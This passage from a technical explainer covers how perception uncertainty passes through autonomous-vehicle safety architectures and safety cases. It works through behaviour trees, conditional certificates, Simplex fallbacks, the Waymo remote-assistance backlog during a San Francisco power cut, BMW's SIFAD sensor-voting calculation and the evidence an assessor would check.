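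The tree's conditions have yes-or-no answers, so a probability needs a cut-off before the tree can use it. The drone's uncertainty ranges with and without a gate overlapped, so any cut-off would sometimes select the wrong branch. The tree also covers only the situations its designers included. With two gates in view, it would select branch 3, and the drone might fly between them. The tree needs another branch that picks one gate.

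*Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Conejo, Puig and colleagues, 2024) describes software that generates behavior trees from the safety analysis that ISO 26262 already requires. The software turns each AND gate in a fault tree into a sequence node, each OR gate into a fallback node and each event into a condition. It then links every hazard to a safe state, such as emergency braking, and puts the hazards with the highest integrity level first.

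They tested the result in a self-driving Renault Mégane with 47 single faults and 33 combinations of faults. The software identified the right fault in 94% of cases on average, typically within 0.15 seconds, and raised a false alarm in 2% of normal cases. The faults were malfunctions, such as driving too fast or leaving the planned path. The test therefore supports using behaviour trees to trigger a response, but it doesn't show whether they work with uncertainty estimates.

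It also revealed two practical problems. One condition checked whether the car was going faster than planned, which happened briefly every time the car began to slow for a bend. The engineers had to choose how long to wait before raising an alarm. A longer wait meant fewer false alarms but later detection. The tree also identified only the first of several simultaneous faults, because a fallback node stops at the first branch that succeeds. If the second fault needs a stronger response, the car doesn't make that response until the first fault is gone.

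### Conditional safety certificates

A conditional safety certificate, or ConSert, specifies which mode of operation is acceptable given what other components can currently guarantee. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021) describes how safety experts check and issue these certificates during development and the systems evaluate them during operation.

Each certificate lists a component's guarantees from best to worst. A guarantee holds if a logical combination of conditions is true. Some conditions are demands, which another component's guarantee must meet, and others are runtime evidence, meaning checks with a yes-or-no result. The last guarantee has no conditions, so the component can always give it.

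One example is a baler that steers and accelerates the tractor pulling it. The main danger is that the tractor moves off unexpectedly while someone is nearby. This is more likely when the field is close to houses, so the baler needs a tractor with stricter safety guarantees there than in open country. If the tractor provides a strict guarantee, the baler may use full automation anywhere. If the guarantee is weaker, the baler may do so only where satellite positioning and a map confirm that the area is suitable. Otherwise, it may not steer the tractor or make it move off from a standstill.

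A planner in a car could have a similar certificate:

| Permitted operation | Demand on perception | Runtime evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 km/h | Pedestrian probabilities correct to within 0.05 | Road is inside the ODD |
| Up to 30 km/h | Detects pedestrians at 40 metres | Road is inside the ODD |
| Pull over | None | None |

Evaluation starts with the components that depend on no others. Suppose dirt covers part of the camera and the lens check fails. Perception can no longer guarantee its probabilities, but it can still guarantee detection at 40 metres. The software passes this result to the planner's certificate, where the first row no longer holds but the second still does, so the car slows to 30 km/h.

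The certificate thus passes information about perception quality across the interface, which the stop-sign recogniser's specification did not. But this information applies to perception as a whole and does not distinguish one pedestrian from another. An engineer could use an uncertainty estimate as runtime evidence, for instance by requiring an error probability below 3.5%. An estimate of 3.4% would then permit 50 km/h and one of 3.6% would not, but the planner would receive neither number. Schneider and colleagues leave the treatment of uncertainty during evaluation to future work.

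### Simplex: a complex controller with a simple one in reserve

The Simplex arrangement lets a vehicle use a controller that nobody can fully verify. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision module that switches between them. It works as follows:

1. During development, engineers calculate the recoverable states, from which the simple controller can always keep the vehicle safe.
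2. During operation, the complex controller proposes a command.
3. The decision module works out the worst state that the vehicle could reach before the next decision. If that state is recoverable, the vehicle carries out the command.
4. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over. The complex controller gets control back once the vehicle is safely inside the recoverable states again.

Suppose a car is driving at 15 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller brakes at 6 metres per second squared and needs 18.8 metres to stop, ignoring any delay in the brakes. The decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, and in that time the complex controller could accelerate the car at 2 metres per second squared. The car would travel 1.5 metres and then need 19.3 metres to stop. The simple controller must therefore take over while the obstacle is still at least 20.8 metres away.

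This calculation assumes that the distance is exact. If the measured distance has a standard deviation of 1 metre, the decision module can add a margin of two standard deviations and switch at 22.8 metres. Assuming normally distributed errors, the true distance is then below 20.8 metres in only about 2% of cases. If perception reports a standard deviation of 0.5 metres when the correct value is 1, the module switches at 21.8 metres and the figure rises to 16%. The simple controller is as reliable as before, but it may take over too late because perception understated its uncertainty.

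A Simplex switch can be one branch of a behaviour tree, and a ConSert can limit the speed at which the complex controller may operate.

### Too many stops and rapid switching

In the braking example, the monitor raises an alarm for 6.5% of the detector's outputs. If the car makes one decision per second, it brakes 234 times an hour, about 176 of them for false alarms. Each decision follows the cost rule, but the car would be unusable. The rule treats the cost of braking as constant, but braking every 15 seconds makes the car more likely to be hit from behind and may lead passengers to switch the system off. Developers therefore need to check the cost over a whole journey as well as for single decisions.

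Wide margins can also leave a car with no path. At the simulated crossroads in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, the car that never requested help treated both unknown objects cautiously, found no way past them and failed in every run.

If the estimated risk alternates between 0.12% and 0.13%, a car with a threshold of 0.125% will repeatedly brake and release the brakes. Switching quickly between two controllers can even make a vehicle unstable when each controller is stable by itself. A common remedy is to use two thresholds. The car might start to brake above 0.125% and stop braking only when the risk falls below 0.08%. Between the thresholds, it sometimes brakes when the single-threshold rule would not, but at 0.08% this adds only 0.36 units of expected loss.

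Engineers can also require a condition to last for a minimum time before the system responds. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (2024) adds monitors to behaviour trees using a logic that can express time limits, such as "no gate in view for two seconds". The delay is acceptable only if the vehicle has time to wait, and in Tempe it did not have time for the one-second delay before emergency braking.

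### A fallback with the same faulty input

If the detector misses a pedestrian, the complex controller, the decision module and the simple controller all receive data showing an empty road. Verifying the simple controller doesn't help, because the proof assumes that the controller is given the correct positions of the obstacles.

Suppose the complex controller's side of the system fails in 1% of difficult encounters and the simple controller fails in one in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in one encounter in a million. If half the failures on the complex side come from missed objects, and the simple controller uses the same detector, both fail in about one encounter in 200, which is 5,000 times as often. Improving the simple controller would hardly lower that rate.

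The fallback therefore needs a source of information that does not fail for the same reason, such as radar that can trigger braking without the camera. *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Gulati and Yan, 2019) also suggests sources outside the vehicle, such as a traffic light that transmits its state by radio as well as showing it. The radio signal would help when glare blinds the camera, but in a power cut the transmitter would probably fail along with the lamps.

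### Many vehicles asking for help at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars normally treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but may occasionally ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog, and in some cases the delayed answers added to congestion. Waymo later paused its service in the area.

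Apart from the traffic jams, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services and one ambulance lost 40 minutes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and in at least one case waited 53 minutes for an answer.

Asking for confirmation at a dark junction is reasonable for a single car, but it failed because one cause made many cars uncertain at once. Waymo (2026) states that about 70 remote assistants were on duty for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. Suppose each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If every car asks once an hour, 50 requests arrive each minute and there is no backlog. If a power cut raises this to 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes,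 600 requests are waiting, and the next car waits more than four minutes, possibly in the middle of a junction.

Outsiders cannot replace these invented rates with real ones. Waymo's account includes no figures for requests or delays, and none of the seven companies that Markey questioned disclosed how often remote assistants intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo's account also does not explain how a car decides to send a request, so the case is evidence about a response that did not scale, but not about how uncertainty passed between the car's components.

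Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. He argued that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo replied that it can add remote assistants when demand rises, as KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports. That helps only if the extra staff start work before a queue of requests has formed. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so freeing them may require answering requests in a particular order.

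Waymo's remedy is to send information about power cuts to all its cars, so that they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out with fewer requests. This works well when the cars share a cause of uncertainty, because one message can resolve a doubt that would otherwise prompt thousands of separate requests. For causes that nobody foresaw, each car also needs a rule for what to do when no answer comes, such as clearing the junction before waiting. Cars should need a stronger reason to ask as the queue grows, so that those with a safe alternative stop asking and leave the assistants free for those without one.

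## Combining component evidence into a safety case

By the end of development, a manufacturer has separate evidence about the detector, the planner, the monitors and the fallback. In the safety case, it has to combine this evidence into a claim about the whole vehicle. Engineers can measure the components and calculate how their failures affect the system. Testing only the finished vehicle would avoid this step, but even a large fleet would need many years to measure rare failures that way.

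### Three sensors and a vote

BMW took this approach for its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road but stays ready to take over. Moritz Werling of BMW and three co-authors describe the method, SIFAD, in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*.

In their introductory example, a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of the three detect her. In 1,000 representative encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The calculation has three steps:

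1. For each sensor, the engineer first treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates this with the test results. This gives a distribution of possible failure probabilities, whose mean follows the same rule of succession as in ReSonAte: (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2). The three means are 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002.
2. The vote fails if two or more sensors miss. If the misses are independent, the probability of this is p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.
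3. With the three means, p is 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, or about 1 in 91,000.

Step 3 needs only the means because no probability in the formula is squared and the three distributions are independent. Using the raw miss rates of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 would give 2 × 10⁻⁶, so allowing for limited data makes the estimate more than five times higher. Under the same distributions, there is still a 5% chance that the true rate is above about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

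Reaching the same estimate by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 stops without a failure. The calculation needs only about a hundredth of that data. (A later example in the paper repeats the three sensor estimates but prints them ten times too small. With those figures, the vote would seem a hundred times safer.)

### What dependence does to the result

The saving in data depends on the assumption that the sensors miss independently. The miss counts do not test this assumption, because they don't show whether two sensors missed the same pedestrian. All the cases in this table are compatible with counts of 0, 1 and 2:

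| Assumption about the misses | Probability that the vote fails | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 0.000011 | 1 |
| Something also blinds two sensors together in 1 of 10,000 encounters | 0.00011 | 10 times |
| All three misses came from 50 encounters with a stationary pedestrian | 0.00020 | 18 times |
| The second sensor's only miss coincided with one of the third's | 0.0020 | 180 times |

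In the second case, 1,000 encounters have a 90% chance of containing no example of the shared cause. The third case estimates the sensors' failure rates separately for the 50 encounters and the other 950, and treats the sensors as independent within each group. In the last case, the vote itself failed once in the test, so its estimated failure rate is 2/1,002.

In the rest of the paper, Werling and colleagues address dependence between sensor failures. They warn that radar and lidar may both miss a stationary object because their software has difficulty separating it from the background. To account for such dependence, they divide the data by shared cause and connect the causes in a Bayesian network. They keep even a weak influence in the model if it affects several sensors. Formulas for dependent failures exist, but Werling and colleagues acknowledge that the degree of dependence is difficult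 to estimate from rare failures.

### From failures to injuries, and what the calculation leaves out

The full method goes on to convert failures into injuries per hour. In a longer example, also with illustrative numbers, a car has stopped between two lanes and the vehicle ahead swerves around it. This happens once every 50 hours, and one in ten failures to react causes a death. If the engineers allow this hazard to cause one death per billion hours, the system may fail to react in only 1 of 2 million encounters.

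The engineers simulate 100,000 such encounters, drawing speeds, positions, detection distances and braking errors from distributions fitted to data. The first design causes 1.1 severe or fatal injuries per million hours, more than seven times the rate for human drivers in the example. Plots of the simulated crashes show that speed is the main cause, so the engineers limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the next lane.

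BMW used SIFAD to develop a product and obtain regulatory approval. Werling and colleagues write that the system performs as expected on the road, but they give no figures to compare with the predicted rates.

In the paper's section on the "propagation of uncertainties", the voting example propagates the assessor's uncertainty about how often each sensor misses, rather than per-input uncertainty. During operation, the vote receives three yes-or-no requests without any sensor's confidence. The simulated distributions of detection distance describe how errors vary between encounters, not how wrong the car's current detection may be.

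### The Karlsruhe and Liverpool methods

Scheerer's 2023 thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, *Evaluating Architectural Safeguards for Uncertain AI Black-Box Components*, starts from the uncertainty of the AI component's predictions. A sensitivity model describes how this uncertainty changes with factors such as brightness and contrast. Scheerer adds the model to Palladio, a tool for describing software architectures and predicting their reliability, so that engineers can compare safeguards before building them.

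Suppose a detector is wrong 1% of the time in good light and 8% in the dark, and 10% of driving is in the dark. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%, or 1.7%. A safeguard that catches half the errors in the dark would reduce this to 1.3%, while one that catches a third of all errors would reduce it to 1.1%.

Scheerer validated the reliability predictions in an automated driving case study by checking that they followed relationships that should plausibly hold. Such a check can expose a prediction that goes in the wrong direction, but it does not show that a predicted failure rate of 1.1% is correct. For systems that adapt during operation, Scheerer also compared the results with those of two existing simulators and reported that they agreed.

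Two years before the drone paper by Arnez and colleagues, *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty* (2020) proposed using Bayesian networks to evaluate how an ML component's uncertainty affects other components. It covers only design time and leaves a method that unifies design-time and run-time uncertainty to future research.

Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a classifier gets its next random input wrong. The researchers, mostly from the University of Liverpool, divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate:

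λ = Σ Opᵢ λᵢ

Here Opᵢ is the probability that an input in operation falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the classifier misclassifies an input in that cell. The method also combines the variances of these estimates into an upper bound on λ. At the system level, engineers search systematically for hazards and use fault trees to work out how low λ must be.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on three synthetic datasets and two standard image collections, and ran case studies with simulated underwater vehicles, a physical ground vehicle and a healthcare application. The results for one synthetic dataset call for caution because the method estimated an error rate of 0.49%, while the classifier's ordinary test error was 1.8%. One possible reason is that the method takes the classifier's most common answer as correct in cells that contain no data. If the classifier is consistently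 wrong in such a cell, the method counts the cell as free of errors.

Dong and colleagues' upper bound also needs checking. It is only 0.0008 percentage points above their estimate, which matches their formula only if the figure they label a variance is actually a standard deviation. If the figure is a variance, the bound should be 0.88%. The calculation also assumes that the estimates for different cells are independent, although one gap in the data could affect thousands of cells.

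| Method | Uncertainty that enters | What comes out | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIFAD | Failure rates and measured errors of each channel | Injuries per hour | Development and approval of a BMW system |
| Scheerer | Predictive uncertainty under different conditions | System reliability, for comparing designs | Plausibility checks and comparison with simulators |
| Dong and colleagues | Error rates in small regions, weighted by use | A component's failure rate with an upper bound | Synthetic and image data, and vehicle and healthcare case studies |

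### Where per-input uncertainty enters the claim

All three methods calculate what to expect before the vehicle drives. The stop-sign example of Kläs and colleagues also gives credit for uncertainty estimates during operation. The target is a probability below 0.002 of missing a sign without a warning, and each further kind of evidence changes the miss rate that the component may have in testing:

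| Evidence included so far | Highest acceptable miss rate |
|---|---|
| Tests inside the ODD only | 0.0020 |
| A 0.05% probability of being outside the ODD, where every output counts as wrong | 0.0015 |
| Warnings that catch at least 30% of misses | 0.0021 |
| A position check that catches about half of the cases outside the ODD | 0.0025 |
| Wrong labels on 0.1% of the test data | 0.0015 |

Per-input uncertainty can enter in the third row. About 200 of the 100,000 test images lead to a miss, and the component gives a warning for 85 of these, or 42.5%. The safety case can claim only 30% because the sample is small and the required confidence is 99.99%. The remaining 0.0015 is then divided by 0.7, the share of misses assumed to come without a warning.

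This calculation treats the uncertainty estimate only as a yes-or-no warning. That is enough if the planner slows down after every warning. But a planner that brakes when the pedestrian probability passes 20% relies on the number itself, so its safety case needs an argument about what that number means and how the planner uses it.

### An argument for one interface

Suppose a manufacturer claims that throughout the ODD, this planner fails to slow in time in fewer than 2 of every 1,000 encounters with pedestrians. (A real target would be much stricter.) The claim rests on four sub-claims, shown here with invented evidence:

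| Sub-claim | Evidence | Doubt left over |
|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian probability is calibrated in the ODD | At night, 80 of 400 objects scored near 20% are pedestrians. Other conditions give similar results | The true share at night could be anywhere from 16% to 24%. Pedestrians the detector never reports have no score |
| The planner uses the probability as intended | With everything else fixed, the car slows whenever the probability passes 20%, and never slows less as it rises | Scenes and combinations of objects that nobody tested |
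| The car meets its target in closed loop | No failures in 3,000 independent simulated encounters | The true failure rate could be 0.1%, and the simulator may differ from the road |
| The monitor detects departures from the tested conditions | It flags 90 of 100 deliberate departures, such as a dirty lens or distorted scores | The true detection rate could be 83%. Other kinds of departure may go undetected |

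Suppose 0.5% of encounters depart from the tested conditions. In the worst case, the car fails in every departure that the monitor does not flag. If the car always responds safely to an alarm, the total failure rate is at most 0.1% + 0.5% × 17%, or 0.185%, just below the target of 0.2%.

The claim is fragile because the monitor's 83% detection rate applies only to the kinds of departure tested. If a fifth of real departures are of other kinds and the monitor misses them all, the total rises to 0.27%. Kläs and colleagues argue that nobody can justify a detection rate for unfamiliar conditions in general, because no dataset represents everything outside the ODD. They recommend using such monitors but giving numerical credit only to checks with a known effect, such as a GPS check of which country the car is in. The 0.1% and 83% limits also hold with 95% confidence each, so they hold together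 with only 90% confidence.

The first two sub-claims matter even if the closed-loop tests succeed, although they do not appear in the sum. As with the stop-sign database, the tests might succeed only because of tuning that retraining the detector would undo. Evidence about calibration and use gives a reason to expect good results beyond the tested encounters, and shows what to check again after a change.

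### Revising the argument with field data

Data from cars in use can strengthen or overturn each sub-claim. Suppose that after six months, 60 of 200 field objects scored near 20% at night, or 30%, turn out to be pedestrians. A difference this large from the test result would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times. Pooling the field and test data would obscure it, because the combined rate is 140 out of 600, or 23%, which looks acceptable. The planner now waits until the true probability is about 30%, although its designers chose 20%, so the team should stop relying on the old calibration at night.

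If the fleet's cars upload only the encounters in which they braked or raised an alarm, the records will contain few of the confident mistakes that the monitor missed. The team therefore also needs a random sample of ordinary driving, with labels that do not depend on the detector under test.

For the three-sensor vote, the team should count how often sensors miss the same pedestrian. Another 9,000 encounters without a miss would lower the calculated failure rate a hundredfold, to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. But the upper limit on the rate of joint misses, estimated directly from all 10,000 encounters, would fall only tenfold, to about 3 in 10,000.

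An unchanged component can still drift out of its ODD. Kläs and colleagues let the probability of being outside the ODD grow over time and estimate it from vehicle locations, recorded images and how often the authorities update traffic signs. If that probability doubles from 0.05% to 0.1%, the acceptable miss rate with warnings falls from 0.0021 to 0.0014. A recogniser that passed with a miss rate of 0.0018 would then no longer support the claim.

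The safety case should state in advance what happens when the evidence gets worse. Werling and colleagues give the example of a team that works around the clock, analysing every manoeuvre in which a car in the fleet brings itself to a safe stop. If unexpected incidents cluster on a stretch of road, the manufacturer must immediately switch the system off there, according to predefined criteria. A similar rule for the interface could make the planner more cautious at night as soon as field data contradict the calibration evidence, while the team investigates.

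### Questions for an assessor

| Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|
| What event does the number give the probability of? | It is the network's confidence score |
| What is the evidence that individual estimates are right? | The component's failure rate is below its limit |
| Where did you measure calibration? | Across the whole test set, with one overall figure |
| What does the planner do when only the uncertainty changes? | Nobody has tested that separately |
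| Why may you multiply the failure probabilities? | The sensors use different technologies |
| How does the case cover objects the detector never reports? | The detector is well calibrated |
| What is the monitor's detection rate based on? | It recognised images from another public dataset |
| What did you check after the last retraining? | Only the component tests, because the interface had not changed |
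| Which field result would make you restrict the system? | We would decide that at the time |

Some of these answers are true but address a different question. For example, using different sensor technologies makes shared failures less likely, but the assessor still needs a count of joint misses, or a calculation of how dependent the failures can be before the claim no longer holds.
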